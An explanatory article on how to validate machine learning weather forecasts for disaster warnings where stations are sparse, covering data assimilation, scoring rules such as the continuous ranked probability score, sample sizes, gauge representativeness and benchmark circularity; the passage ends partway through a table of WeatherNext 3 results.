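# Validating machine learning weather forecasts for life-saving warnings where observations are sparse

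## How weather warnings are made and checked

A weather warning is an official notice that dangerous weather is likely at a stated place and time. National weather services issue most warnings, and for about seventy years they have relied on physics-based models, which compute the coming weather by solving equations for the motion, heat and moisture of the air. Machine learning models, which are newer, learn from decades of past weather data how one state of the atmosphere follows another. Weather services now use them alongside physics-based models, and sometimes in preference to them, when deciding whether to warn people of cyclones, floods and extreme heat. A machine learning model needs validation, a judgement that its forecasts are fit for a particular use in a particular place. Validation depends on local weather measurements, which are scarce in much of Africa, South Asia and the Pacific.

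The United Nations wants early warning systems to protect everyone on Earth by the end of 2027. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO, 2023), the UN's weather agency, defines a multi-hazard early warning system as one that warns people of approaching dangerous weather and guides how governments, communities and individuals respond. In November 2026, 136 countries, 70% of the total, reported having one, 17 more than in March 2025, according to Global Issues' *From Japan to Rwanda, early warnings are saving lives* (2026). Small island developing states were well behind a year earlier, at 43%, according to WMO's *Global Status of Multi-Hazard Early Warning Systems 2025* (2025). These figures count governments' own reports that a system exists and don't measure how accurate its forecasts are.

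Disaster mortality is 6.1 times higher in countries with limited or moderate warning systems than in countries with fuller ones, Global Issues reported from the same UN count. Wealth probably explains part of the difference, since countries that can afford full warning systems can also afford sturdier houses and better hospitals. The evidence from Lake Victoria is more direct. Storms there capsize boats and kill thousands of people a year, and forecasts tailored to the lake have cut weather-related deaths by an estimated 30%, according to Eos (2025), the magazine of the American Geophysical Union.

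### From observation to analysis

Global Issues reported that a tea farmer in Karongi, a district of western Rwanda, recently received a warning through women's cooperatives, text messages, local radio and loudspeakers that heavy rain was likely within 48 hours. She reinforced her terraces, cleared her water channels and stored her dried leaves before the downpour.

A weather warning starts with observations, most of them from space. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental centre that provides forecasts to much of the world, receives about 800 million observations a day. After quality control, it makes about 60 million available to its forecasting system, most of them from some 90 satellite instruments, according to ECMWF's *From space to forecast* (2026). Satellites detect radiation, from which computers must infer temperature and humidity. Ground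 stations, weather balloons, aircraft and ships are therefore still needed to help calibrate the satellite instruments, reveal their biases and supply local detail that satellites cannot always capture.

Observations leave gaps, so the centre combines them with a short forecast that it started a few hours earlier, called the background, which has a value everywhere. Meteorologists call this process data assimilation. Its product is the analysis, the best estimate of the atmosphere's present state. For a single temperature the arithmetic is simple:

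analysis = background + K × (observation − background), where K = b² / (b² + o²)

Here b is the typical error of the background and o that of the observation. Suppose the background is 30 °C with a typical error of 2 °C, and a station reads 33 °C with a typical error of 1 °C. Then K is 0.8, the analysis is 32.4 °C, and its typical error falls to about 0.9 °C. Without the station, the analysis stays at 30 °C, with the full error of 2 °C. Operational systems do this for a vast number of values at once and use each observation to correct surrounding values as well, but where observations are few, the analysis is still largely an earlier forecast.

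The difference between observation and background also helps to catch faulty instruments. ECMWF tracks these differences over time for each type of instrument and each area, and looks for unusual behaviour, according to its *Behind every forecast* (2026). The check is harder to interpret at a lone station because, without neighbouring stations for comparison, a large difference may mean either a broken thermometer or a bad forecast.

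A reanalysis applies the same procedure to past decades with one fixed system, which gives a consistent global weather record. The best known is ECMWF's ERA5, which has hourly values back to 1940 on a grid of about 31 kilometres. It is the usual training set for machine learning weather models.

### Two kinds of forecast model

A physics-based model divides the atmosphere into boxes, each with its own wind, temperature, pressure and moisture. Starting from the analysis, it computes how fast each value is changing, uses those rates to calculate the values a few minutes later, and repeats. ECMWF's Integrated Forecasting System (IFS) has boxes about 9 kilometres wide in more than a hundred layers. With a step of seven and a half minutes, a ten-day forecast takes 1,920 steps on a supercomputer. The model represents anything smaller than a box, such as a single thundercloud, only through simplified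 formulas. This is a particular weakness in the tropics, where thunderclouds bring much of the rain.

A machine learning weather model replaces the equations with a neural network, which is a long series of multiplications and additions. To set the network's coefficients, a training program feeds it the state of the atmosphere at one moment in ERA5, compares the output with the ERA5 state six hours later, and adjusts the coefficients to reduce the difference. The program repeats this over about forty years of weather. To make a forecast, the network takes today's analysis, often together with the one from six hours before, and computes the state six hours ahead. That output becomes the next input, and after forty rounds the forecast reaches ten days.

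Training a machine learning model takes many specialised chips days or weeks, but it happens once. The trained model can then produce a ten-day forecast in minutes on a single chip, because it takes forty large steps instead of nearly two thousand small ones, usually on a coarser grid. A weather service without a supercomputer can run such a model itself, but obtaining the starting conditions is harder. The model needs a value in every grid box, while observations are scattered, indirect and different from hour to hour. Data assimilation turns them into a complete grid, using a background that normally comes from a physics-based model. Some newer systems work from observations directly, but most machine learning forecasts still start from an analysis made by a large centre's physics-based system, including any errors in it.

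Small errors in the analysis grow with lead time, the time between issuing a forecast and the time it applies to. Forecasters therefore run an ensemble, a set of forecasts for the same time with slightly different starting states or model behaviour. If 20 of 50 forecasts predict more than 50 millimetres of rain in a district, the raw probability of that much rain is 40%. Models that need less computing power allow larger ensembles, but all the members can still be wrong if they are based on the same poor analysis.

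### From forecast to alert

Many weather services use forecasts computed by centres abroad. WMO's *Early Warnings for All in Focus* (2025) found that 76% of its members use the forecast products it helps to share, and that 12% have internet connections slower than 10 megabits per second, which limits how much of a large forecast they can receive in time. In 62 assessments of national capacity to monitor and forecast hazards, WMO rated capacity as basic for half of the members and below basic for another 16%.

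The incoming forecast gives averages over grid boxes, but a farmer needs a forecast for one hillside. In post-processing, a statistical program compares past forecasts with past local measurements and corrects today's forecast for the errors it finds. For example, if a valley is always two degrees colder than the average for its box, the program lowers the valley's forecast by two degrees. This correction isn't possible where no one has taken local measurements.

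A forecaster then judges the result. Forecasters in tropical Africa have had good reason not to pass on computed rainfall unaltered. *The African SWIFT project* (Parker, Blyth and colleagues, 2021), an account of a British and African research programme, quotes the verdict that the global physics-based models of a few years ago were "hardly better than climatology" there, meaning the seasonal average. Large-scale features, such as the waves that travel westward across West Africa, were easier to predict than the rain itself, so forecasters could map those features by hand and infer the rain from them. In the programme's trial of a finer-scale ensemble, 24-hour forecasts showed the potential to place rain to within roughly 150 kilometres, and to within 50 when forecasters added their own analysis.

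The service also needs a probability threshold for issuing warnings. A simple rule from decision theory sets it by comparing the cost of acting with the loss that acting prevents. If clearing a field early costs 10 dollars and saves 100 dollars of crop when the storm comes, acting pays on average whenever the probability of the storm exceeds 10%. Evacuating a town costs far more, so its threshold is different. The rule works only if the probabilities are well calibrated, meaning that the storm comes on about one in ten of the days when its stated chance is 10%.

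Warnings have to reach people in a form they can use. Before Tropical Cyclone Gezani struck Madagascar in February 2026, door-to-door visits under a Red Cross plan brought warnings and evacuation support to 80,000 to 100,000 people, according to Global Issues. A better forecast model does not replace that work, and a model's score against past weather does not measure it.

### Scoring forecasts and warnings

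Verification is the scoring of forecasts against what happened. For quantities such as temperature or wind speed, the commonest measure is the root mean square error. For N forecasts f and the matching observed values o,

RMSE = √[ (1/N) × Σ (f − o)² ]

Root mean square error gives large errors extra weight because it squares them. Four errors of 1, 1, 1 and 5 degrees average 2 degrees, but their root mean square is 2.6. The measure penalises a forecast twice if it puts a violent storm 50 kilometres from its true position, once for predicting rain where none fell and once for missing the rain elsewhere. A forecast of light rain over the whole area can have a lower error and still be useless for a warning. Many machine learning weather models train on some form of squared error, which rewards this kind of smoothing.

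An error of 2 degrees may be excellent in a changeable climate and poor in a steady one, so meteorologists also compute skill, the improvement over a simple reference forecast such as climatology:

skill = 1 − (error of the forecast / error of the reference)

A perfect forecast has a skill of 1, and one no better than the reference has a skill of 0. Forecasts have long had lower skill in the tropics than elsewhere. Parker and colleagues cited a 2012 finding that rainfall forecasts one day ahead in the tropics had about the same skill as forecasts six days ahead outside the tropics, and they saw little improvement since.

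Warnings are yes-or-no decisions, and a two-by-two table sums them up. The numbers here are invented, for one district over 1,000 days:

| | Heavy rain | No heavy rain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 14 hits | 21 false alarms | 35 |
| No warning | 6 misses | 959 quiet days | 965 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The hit rate is the share of dangerous events that had a warning, 14 out of 20, or 70%. The false alarm ratio is the share of warnings after which no event came, 21 out of 35, or 60%. Neither figure means much alone. If the service lowered its warning threshold, it might catch 18 of the 20 events but issue, say, 62 false alarms, which would raise the false alarm ratio to 78%. The share of days on which the service was right is a poor measure, because a service that never issued a warning would be right on 98% of them.

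### Where observations are missing

In 2019 WMO's members agreed on the Global Basic Observing Network, a minimum standard for what countries' weather stations must measure, how often, and how countries must share the data. In the least developed countries and small island states, only 9% of the required surface stations and 13% of the required upper-air stations, which send up balloons, report to that standard. These figures are from WMO's baseline, as cited in the *Annual Programme Narrative Progress Report* (2026) of the Systematic Observations Financing Facility (SOFF), the UN fund that pays for such stations. Across 39 fragile and conflict-affected states, seven surface stations report. In October 2025 WMO said that the number of compliant stations in the least developed countries had tripled in two years, but that none of these countries yet had all the stations it needed.

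Africa has the thinnest network of weather stations of any continent. It has an eighth of the recommended density of stations that meet WMO standards, and fewer reporting surface stations than Germany, according to WMO and World Bank figures that Eos cites. Chad supplied 3% of its required surface observations in October 2024. Radar, which can detect rain between gauges, is scarcer still. In 2021, Parker and colleagues called the number of weather radars in tropical Africa insignificant. Tanzania has since added five, for a total of seven, the most of any country in East and Central Africa.

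In the Pacific, which covers 15% of the world's surface according to SOFF, about 10% of surface stations and six upper-air stations comply. Existing stations do not always report their data. From April 2025 to March 2026, 40 climate stations in 17 Pacific countries and territories delivered 246 of the 480 monthly reports due (51%), according to the Global Climate Observing System (GCOS, 2026).

These gaps do harm in three places, one of which is the forecast's starting state. With few observations to correct the background, the analysis keeps the background's errors, and both kinds of model carry them forward. New stations can reduce these errors as soon as they start reporting. ECMWF's experiments suggest a possible gain of around 30% in Africa, although accounts of the result differ. SOFF describes a cut in forecast errors of "more than 30%", while WMO describes a reduction in forecast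 uncertainty of "up to 30%".

New weather stations cannot supply the past observations missing from training data. Eos reported that Africa now has less than a third of the weather stations it once had. In Rwanda, the number of active stations fell from more than 50 to fewer than 10 during and after the 1994 genocide, and recovery took nearly 15 years. For those years, a reanalysis has fewer local observations and relies more on satellites and its own physics-based model. A machine learning weather model trained on that reanalysis learns the physics-based model's biases along with the weather. The gaps also affect post-processing, which needs a long local record.

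Sparse observations also weaken the ground truth, the measurement or estimate against which forecasts are checked. Karongi lies on Lake Kivu, where floods in 2023 killed at least 595 people in Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Eos reported that scientists could not determine with confidence whether climate change had made the rain heavier, because rainfall data were too scarce and too hard to obtain. Extreme weather also destroys the instruments that would record it, as in the floods of 2000, when Mozambique lost most of its weather stations.

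When gauges are missing, the two-by-two table counts some hits as false alarms. Suppose that in the invented district the gauges catch only half of the heavy rain, regardless of whether the service had warned. Of the 14 hits, 7 now look like false alarms, and of the 6 misses, 3 look like days without heavy rain. The measured hit rate is still 70%, but the false alarm ratio rises from 60% to 80%, making a useful warning service look unreliable.

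Scoring forecasts against an analysis or reanalysis fills the gaps in observations but brings a different bias. If the reference data over a district are mostly an earlier forecast from a physics-based model, a machine learning model trained on similar fields can score well by reproducing the same errors. Stations outside the international exchange can provide a more independent check if their readings have not gone into those data. The Trans-African Hydro-Meteorological Observatory, for example, has installed more than 750 low-cost stations in 23 African countries and shares their data with a national agency in each, according to Eos.

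## What statistics can show when events are rare and stations are few

A weather service has to judge from a limited record whether a new model is better than the old one. In a data-sparse region, the record contains few dangerous events, and few instruments measured them. A record this small limits what statistics can show, however good the new model is.

### Scoring probabilities

Root mean square error compares a single forecast with a single observation, so it ignores the spread of an ensemble. The usual measure for probability forecasts is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), for which lower is better. For an ensemble of N members x and an observed value y,

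CRPS = (1/N) × Σ |xᵢ − y| − (1/2N²) × Σ Σ |xᵢ − xⱼ|

The first term is the average distance between the members and the observation. The second is half the average distance between the members, and subtracting it gives credit for spread. Suppose four members predict 0, 20, 40 and 60 millimetres of rain, and 50 falls. The first term is 25 and the second 12.5, so the CRPS is 12.5 millimetres. A single forecast of 30 millimetres, the average of the four, has no spread, so its CRPS is its absolute error of 20 millimetres. Spread improves the score only when the uncertainty is real. If 30 millimetres had fallen, the single forecast would have scored 0 and the ensemble 7.5.

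For a full probability distribution the formula is

CRPS = ∫ [F(z) − 1(y ≤ z)]² dz

where F(z) is the forecast probability of at most z millimetres, and 1(y ≤ z) equals 1 if at most z fell and 0 otherwise. The CRPS thus adds up the squared errors of the probabilities at every possible rainfall threshold. The squared error at one threshold is called the Brier score. Analysts can also split the CRPS into a part for calibration and a part for how well the forecasts tell wet days from dry ones.

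The CRPS is a proper score, so forecasters get the best expected result by stating the probabilities they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of flood rain is 30%. With squared error, stating 30% gives an expected penalty of 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21, and stating any other probability gives a larger penalty. With absolute error, stating 30% gives an expected penalty of 0.42, while stating 0% gives 0.30. A service that chose its model by absolute error would therefore favour one that always gave rare floods a probability of zero.

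### The forecaster's dilemma

Scoring models only on the days when disaster struck turns a proper score into an improper one, so a model that always predicts disaster does very well. This is a problem when people ask, after a disaster, which model predicted it. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) showed this with 10,000 simulated cases and three forecasts. A "perfect" forecast used everything predictable about each case, an "unconditional" one always gave the long-term average, and an "extremist" one added 2.5 standard deviations to the perfect forecast.

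| Forecast | Mean squared error, all cases | Mean squared error, highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Unconditional | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist forecast is by far the worst overall but the best on the extreme cases. Lerch and colleagues found the same reversal when they calculated the CRPS only on those cases. The hit rate alone has the same weakness, since a model that warns of a flood every day gets a perfect hit rate. Lerch and colleagues also found that the reversal disappears when the outcome is highly predictable. Tropical rainfall is hard to predict, so judging forecasts only on extreme cases is especially misleading there.

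The standard remedy keeps every day in the sample but scores only part of the range of outcomes. The threshold-weighted CRPS adds up the squared errors only above a chosen threshold, such as 40 millimetres. For an ensemble, this is the same as raising every value below 40 to 40 and then applying the ordinary formula. *How Wet-Biased Datasets Shape the Training and Mislead the Evaluation* (2026), a study of short-range rain forecasts, uses this version because differences between radar echoes too weak to count as rain dominated the ordinary score. In the four-member example, the weighted score is 6.25 when 50 millimetres falls and 1.25 on a dry day. An ensemble with all four members at 60 would score 20 on the dry day, so the score now penalizes false alarms. In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, the weighted score again ranked the extremist forecast last, at 0.575. The perfect forecast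 scored 0.018 and the unconditional one 0.019, a difference that would be hard to detect in a short record.

Weighting cannot make up for missing events. Lerch and colleagues found that statistical tests based on weighted scores were not consistently better at identifying the superior forecast than tests based on unweighted scores, and that at very high thresholds the weighted tests could favour the worse forecast. If no observation in the sample exceeds the threshold, the weighted score depends only on how much probability each model placed above it, and the model that gave floods a lower probability scores better. After two seasons that happened to have no flood, a model that underestimates flood risk would therefore score better than one that estimates it correctly.

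*Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* (Brehmer and Strokorb, 2019) proves a more general limit. Suppose a forecast gives extreme rain very little chance, and a tiny share of another forecast that gives it much more is mixed in. Far enough into the extremes, the second forecast dominates the mixture, yet the expected score hardly changes. Arbitrarily large differences of this kind can leave the expected value of any proper score almost unchanged. A good average score is therefore weak evidence for a model's probabilities of floods larger than any in the record.

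Taggart also proposed a threshold-weighted score for single-valued forecasts in *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (2021). Biegert, Zhang and colleagues showed in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) that this score can penalise a false alarm three times as heavily as an equally large miss. With a threshold of 50 millimetres, forecasting 40 when 60 falls adds 100 to the score, while forecasting 60 when 40 falls adds 300. For most flood warnings, however, a miss does more harm than a false alarm. In their tests on record-breaking weather, the choice of score changed which model ranked first.

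### How many events a comparison needs

Suppose a district has three days of flood rain a season. Over two seasons, model A predicts five of the six and model B predicts four. The Wilson interval gives the range of true hit rates that are reasonably compatible with such a count. For a share p of n events it is

[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96 for a 95% interval. Model A's true hit rate could be anywhere from about 0.44 to 0.97, and model B's from 0.30 to 0.90. On this evidence, model A might miss more than half of all floods or almost none, and model B might be the better of the two.

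Now suppose the true hit rates are 0.8 and 0.6, so that model B misses twice as many floods. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each model needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.4) / (0.8 − 0.6)² ≈ 80 events

if the two samples are independent. At three events a season, that takes some 27 seasons, even if each model has a district to itself. No model stays the same for so long. Nath, Sow and colleagues (2026), in *Suitable Measures for the Potential Operational Utility of AI NWP Rainfall Forecasts*, note that even ECMWF's physics-based ensemble was not a fixed standard between 2020 and 2025, because ECMWF refined its grid and changed how it computes rain. A service can run today's model on past seasons instead, but it needs gauge records for those seasons, and the model must not have trained on them.

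Testing both models on the same events, called pairing, usually reduces the number of events needed. Only the events that one model catches and the other misses then help show which is better. If model A alone catches 25% of events and model B alone catches 5%, the test needs about 57 events, or 19 seasons. The reduction depends on the models tending to miss the same events, and there is none if their misses are unrelated. Pairing also shows that the first two seasons revealed little, because model A's lead of five to four rests on one event that only A caught, or at most on three events, two caught only by A and one only by B.

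Pooling similar districts brings in events faster. Ten districts with three events each supply 30 a season, and 57 would take two seasons if every event were independent. But one storm often floods several districts, and a model that misplaces the storm is wrong in all of them. If each storm hits m districts, and the correlation between districts in how the two models compare is ρ, the number of events needed grows by a factor of

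1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With ten districts and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 5.5, so ten flooded districts carry about as much information as two independent ones.

| Comparison | Events needed | Seasons |
|---|---|---|
| Different events for each model, one district each | 80 per model | 27 |
| Same events, one district | 57 | 19 |
| Same events, ten independent districts | 57 | 2 |
| Same events, ten districts, correlation 0.1 | 108 | 4 |
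| Same events, ten districts, correlation 0.5 | 314 | 11 |

Distant districts with a similar climate therefore add more evidence than close neighbours do. The districts have to be similar in ways that affect the forecast, because a model may do well on a coast and badly in the hills behind it, and the pooled hit rate would then describe neither place. Forecasts of the same storm made one, two and three days ahead don't count as three separate events either.

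Scoring every day with the CRPS gives a service far more data than counting floods, so it can often show sooner that one model is better in general, but that model may not be better on flood days. The Diebold–Mariano test, the usual way to compare such scores, divides the average difference between two models' scores by its standard error, allowing for the similarity of neighbouring days. Nath and colleagues use it with a correction for small samples. Another method, the block bootstrap, repeatedly draws random runs of consecutive days from the record and recalculates the difference for each draw. Analyses that don't allow for dependence between scores can look more certain than they are. Biegert and colleagues treated scores from different places and days as independent, and cautioned that allowing for the dependence would probably widen their confidence intervals.

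### Gauges, grid boxes and errors in the ground truth

Neighbouring stations add few storms to the count, but they greatly improve the measurement of each one. A rain gauge collects water over a few hundred square centimetres. A grid box 25 kilometres wide, typical of machine learning weather models, covers 625 square kilometres, and ECMWF tells users to read a grid value as an average over the box, not as the weather at a point. The resulting mismatch, called representativeness error, remains even if the gauge and the forecast are both faultless.

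In *Accounting for Representativeness in the Verification of Ensemble Precipitation Forecasts*, Ben Bouallegue, Haiden and colleagues (2020) used about 5,000 European gauge readings a day to compare rain at single gauges with the average of all gauges in the surrounding square. For squares 18 kilometres wide, the standard deviation of daily rain at a gauge was about twice the square root of the area average, both in millimetres. If the average is 25 millimetres, a gauge in the square typically differs from it by around 10. The mismatch grows with the size of the square.

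Temperature varies more smoothly, but hills increase the variation. According to a formula in a 2020 ECMWF technical memorandum, a thermometer reading differs from the average over its 25-kilometre box by about 0.5 °C on level ground. The difference is about 1.6 °C if the station is 200 metres above or below the model's terrain, even after a standard correction for height.

*Could a perfect model ever satisfy the forecaster?*, by Zsoter, Goeber and Richardson, uses a thought experiment to test how far the difference between average and local rainfall can alone lower a forecast's score. It treats the average of all the gauges in each box as a perfect model's forecast and the highest gauge in the box as the truth. On the equitable threat score, where 1 is a perfect forecast and 0 is no better than chance, the perfect model reached about 0.8 in winter for rain above 1 millimetre but only about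 0.5 for rain above 50 millimetres. Its score for the 50-millimetre events was highest when a box average of around 30 millimetres counted as a forecast of the event. A forecaster who waits for the model to predict 50 millimetres will therefore miss many local floods, even when the model has predicted the box average correctly.

The mismatch can also distort a comparison between models. Ben Bouallegue and colleagues corrected for it by adding random variation of the measured size to each ensemble member before scoring. The correction changed the CRPS of ECMWF's rainfall ensemble by 12% one day ahead but made no significant difference after a week, when ordinary forecast errors are much larger. They warned that an ensemble with too much spread for its own grid can look well calibrated against gauges, and that ignoring observation errors can rank competing systems wrongly. A machine learning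 model on a 25-kilometre grid and a physics-based model on a 9-kilometre grid have different mismatches with the same gauge, so part of any gap between their raw scores may reflect grid size.

The correction depends on a dense gauge network. The European study needed at least five gauges in a square to estimate the square's average. Lowering the assumed mismatch to agree with estimates from American radar and a fine-scale model reduced the 12% effect to 9%. Many African grid boxes contain no gauge at all, so a service there would have to borrow values from another climate. The European values may well be too small for thunderstorm rain, which is very patchy.

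Random errors in the ground truth make real differences between models look smaller. Suppose two models have true root mean square errors of 6 and 8 millimetres, and the gauge differs from the box average by 10. The measured errors are √(36 + 100) = 11.7 and √(64 + 100) = 12.8, so a 25% advantage looks like 9%. Gauge errors also shrink differences in hit rates, because days without flood rain far outnumber days with it, and even a low rate of false reports adds many spurious events. Suppose a 150-day season has three flood-rain days, and the gauge records 90% of them but wrongly shows flood rain on 1% of the other days. It then records about 2.7 real events and 1.5 spurious ones a season. If neither model warns on the spurious days, hit rates of 0.8 and 0.6 appear as 0.52 and 0.39. The unpaired test then needs about 230 recorded events per model instead of 80, and 55 seasons instead of 27.

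Errors that the ground truth shares with one of the models are worse, because more data will not remove them and can make a wrong conclusion look more certain. Suppose the true temperature is 38 °C, but a reanalysis with no local station to correct it gives 35 °C. A model that learned from the reanalysis predicts 35.5 °C, and a competitor predicts 37 °C. The first model looks better when scored against the reanalysis, with an error of 0.5 °C instead of 2 °C, but its true error is 2.5 °C and the competitor's is 1 °C.

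One partial safeguard is to score forecasts against several sources and check whether their ranking holds. Nath and colleagues use three rainfall datasets for Africa because they consider none of them the unambiguous truth. Another is to account for disagreement between sources in the score. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (2026), a study of record heat, scores forecasts against one reference dataset while treating another as the truth, and then swaps the two. Neither method can detect an error that all the sources share.

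### Deciding when to warn

In symbols, the rule for setting a warning threshold is to warn when the probability p of a flood exceeds the cost of acting, C, divided by the loss that acting prevents, L:

p > C / L

Meteorologists call C / L the cost-loss ratio. Losses that would happen anyway, such as damage to a bridge that nobody can move, do not count towards L. In the next example, acting costs $10,000 and prevents $100,000 of losses, so the threshold is again 10%.

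Because squared error favours smooth forecasts, the model with the lower average error can be less useful for warnings. In a hypothetical district, two models both correctly predict no rain on 900 of 1,000 days. The other 100 days are unsettled, and 100 millimetres of rain falls on 20 of them and 10 millimetres on 80. A smooth model predicts the average, 28 millimetres, on all 100 unsettled days. A sharp model predicts 100 millimetres on 35 of them, including 14 of the 20 days when that much falls, and 10 millimetres on the rest. The root mean square error on the unsettled days is 36 millimetres for the smooth model and 47 for the sharp one, although the smooth model never predicts 100 millimetres.

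If the service warns whenever the forecast exceeds 50 millimetres, the smooth model never triggers a warning, and 20 missed floods cost 2 million dollars. With the sharp model, 35 warnings cost 350,000 dollars and 6 missed floods cost 600,000, a total of 950,000. The service could cut the smooth model's total to 1 million dollars by lowering its trigger to 28 millimetres, which would produce 100 warnings and no missed floods. But the service can learn only from a local record that 28 millimetres from this model means a 20% chance of flood rain.

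Raeth and Ludwig (2025), in *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill*, found similar reversals with real forecasts. They compared ArchesWeatherGen, a machine learning ensemble, with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble over Europe in 2021. The two had similar CRPS for temperature. In a simulated decision about protecting crops from frost 15 days ahead, the machine learning model led to costs up to 15% lower for hardy crops and up to 11% higher for sensitive ones. In a simulated decision about heat protection ten days ahead, its costs were up to 9% lower at the highest temperature thresholds. Raeth and Ludwig devised their own cost functions and scored each ensemble against a different reference dataset, so the percentages are less certain than the general finding that the ranking depends on the decision.

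The Brier score is proportional to the avoidable expense averaged over users whose cost-loss ratios are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the CRPS adds up Brier scores over every rainfall threshold. Flood warnings concern only high rainfall and mostly low cost-loss ratios, so a model can score well overall and still do badly in the cases that matter for flood warnings.

Relative economic value measures a forecast for one kind of user at a time:

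value = (expense with climatology − expense with the forecast) / (expense with climatology − expense with a perfect forecast)

Here climatology means always acting or never acting, whichever is cheaper in the long run. In the invented district, never acting costs 2 million dollars and a perfect forecast 200,000, so the sharp model's value is (2,000 − 950) / (2,000 − 200), in thousands of dollars, or 0.58. For a user whose protection costs half of the avoidable loss, the same 35 warnings and 6 misses cost 2.35 million dollars, so ignoring the forecast would be cheaper. The sharp model has positive value only for ratios of protection cost to avoidable loss between about 0.006 and 0.4. Its value is highest at a ratio of 0.02, which equals the share of days with flood rain.

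An ensemble can serve a wider range of users than a single forecast because each user can act at a different probability. In *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026), a single machine learning forecast one day ahead had value for cost-loss ratios from about 0.06 to 0.56, and the ensemble had value for ratios from 0.01 to 0.89. The gain at low ratios matters most for flood warnings where preparation is cheap and lives are at risk.

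Published values can still be too optimistic for a service with a short record. *MW-Nowcast* (2026), a study of forecasts of extreme rain up to six hours ahead, tries every available probability threshold for each user and reports the highest value. A service must choose its threshold before the season begins. If it bases that choice on six past floods, the threshold that would have worked best may depend more on those six storms than on the model.

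## Comparisons with reanalysis and with weather stations

Most published scores for machine learning weather models come from forecasts of a past year. Researchers start the model from the recorded state of the atmosphere on each day of that year, run it for ten or fifteen days, and compare its output with a reanalysis or an analysis. The comparison covers the whole world, but where few stations report, it tests the forecast against another model's estimate. Scores against station observations can be quite different.

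### How a standard benchmark works

*WeatherBench 2* (Rasp, Hoyer and colleagues, 2023) sets out a test that developers still use. The test year is 2020, which developers had kept out of their models' training data. Each model makes two forecasts a day, usually starting from the state of the atmosphere in ERA5 at midnight and at noon. To avoid penalising models with coarser grids, a program averages all the forecasts and ERA5 onto a common grid. It then calculates the root mean square error of single forecasts and the CRPS of ensembles for variables such as temperature, wind and humidity.

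The common grid is coarse: near the equator, each box is about 165 kilometres wide and covers slightly more ground than Rwanda. The headline scores also average over the whole globe, weighting each box by its area, and Africa makes up about 6% of the Earth's surface. If a rival model's errors were similar everywhere, a model with 20% larger average errors over Africa could still score better overall by having 2% smaller errors everywhere else. The benchmark's website also gives regional scores.

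Rasp, Hoyer and colleagues advised caution with the rainfall scores, because ERA5 often differs greatly from rain gauges and radar. ECMWF's physics-based forecast did best on a score that sorts days into dry, light rain and heavy rain, but the order reversed on root mean square error, which gives smooth forecasts better scores. The researchers left out weather stations because stations are unevenly distributed, vary in quality and may not represent the grid box around them.

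ERA5 remains a common reference. *Efficient probabilistic weather forecasting at quarter-degree resolution* (2026) tests a new ensemble on forecasts for 2020 that start from ERA5. *AIMIP Phase 1* (2026), a comparison of machine learning weather and climate models, requires participants to train their models on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2014 and scores the models against ERA5, though it acknowledges that observations constrain ERA5's surface rainfall poorly. *WeatherReal* (2024) is an alternative benchmark that uses station readings.

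### Why the comparison is partly circular

The test is circular because its ground truth contains the same biases that the model learned in training. Leaving the test year out of the training data prevents the model from passing by memorising the weather, but it doesn't remove those biases.

One sign of this is that the errors of machine learning models in the WeatherBench 2 results zigzag every six hours. ERA5 processes observations in 12-hour blocks. In the first six hours after midnight, a machine learning model only has to imitate ERA5's physics-based model. In the next six, it must also predict how a new block of observations will shift the reanalysis, which is harder. The zigzag therefore comes from how ECMWF built ERA5 rather than from the weather.

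Starting from ERA5 also gives a model information that a live forecast would not have. The ERA5 state for midnight uses observations from up to nine hours later, whereas the analysis available to a live forecast uses observations from only the next three hours. Rasp, Hoyer and colleagues cite a test in which this kind of difference changed the errors of GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model, by up to 5%. They also found that versions of two models started from ECMWF's operational analysis had very similar scores to those started from ERA5, so the later observations explain little of the models' success. *A Foundation Model for the Earth System* (2024), which introduced Microsoft's model Aurora, avoids the problem by starting the model from the operational analysis and scoring it against that analysis.

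Except for rain, WeatherBench 2 scores ECMWF's physics-based forecast against ECMWF's own operational analysis, because the forecast would already have an error at its start time if it were scored against ERA5. This is fair in that each forecast is compared with the data it started from, but it also hides each system's biases.

The choice of reference may matter little for average conditions. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) found broadly consistent results with ERA5 and with the operational analysis, for the models and variables it tested against both. But the choice can change which model scores best on record heat. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) counted how often in 2022 a grid box over land was hotter than it had been in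 the same month and at the same hour in any year from 1979 to 2017. ERA5 had about 623,000 such cases and the operational analysis 796,000, but only 317,000 appeared in both.

The ranking of models changed with the reference dataset. A version of Google DeepMind's GenCast trained on ERA5 clearly beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble when scored against ERA5, but did worst of all the models when scored against the operational analysis. Machine learning models adapted to the operational analysis clearly beat the ensemble when scored against that analysis, but had mixed results against ERA5. Wessel and colleagues consider the operational analysis more reliable because it uses a newer model, a finer grid and more observations. It is systematically cooler than ERA5 over much of the tropics and South Asia, so the two references disagree in some of the regions where stations are scarce.

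### WeatherNext 3

WeatherNext 3, an ensemble model from Google, has the leading results of this kind as of late 2026. Its predecessor was trained on ERA5 and ECMWF's operational data, to which Rasp, Babenko and colleagues (*WeatherNext 3*, 2026) added satellite images, satellite-based rainfall estimates and station readings. A separate part of the network, called the station head, predicts temperature and humidity at any point on Earth from the simulated weather, the point's elevation and whether it is on land or sea. The comparisons below use different kinds of ground truth.

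| Forecast and competitor | Ground truth | Reduction in CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| Upper-air weather, against WeatherNext 2, in 2024 | ECMWF analysis | About 5% |
| Upper-air weather, against ECMWF's machine learning ensemble, July–August 2026 | ECMWF analysis, in two versions | About 10% in the first week |
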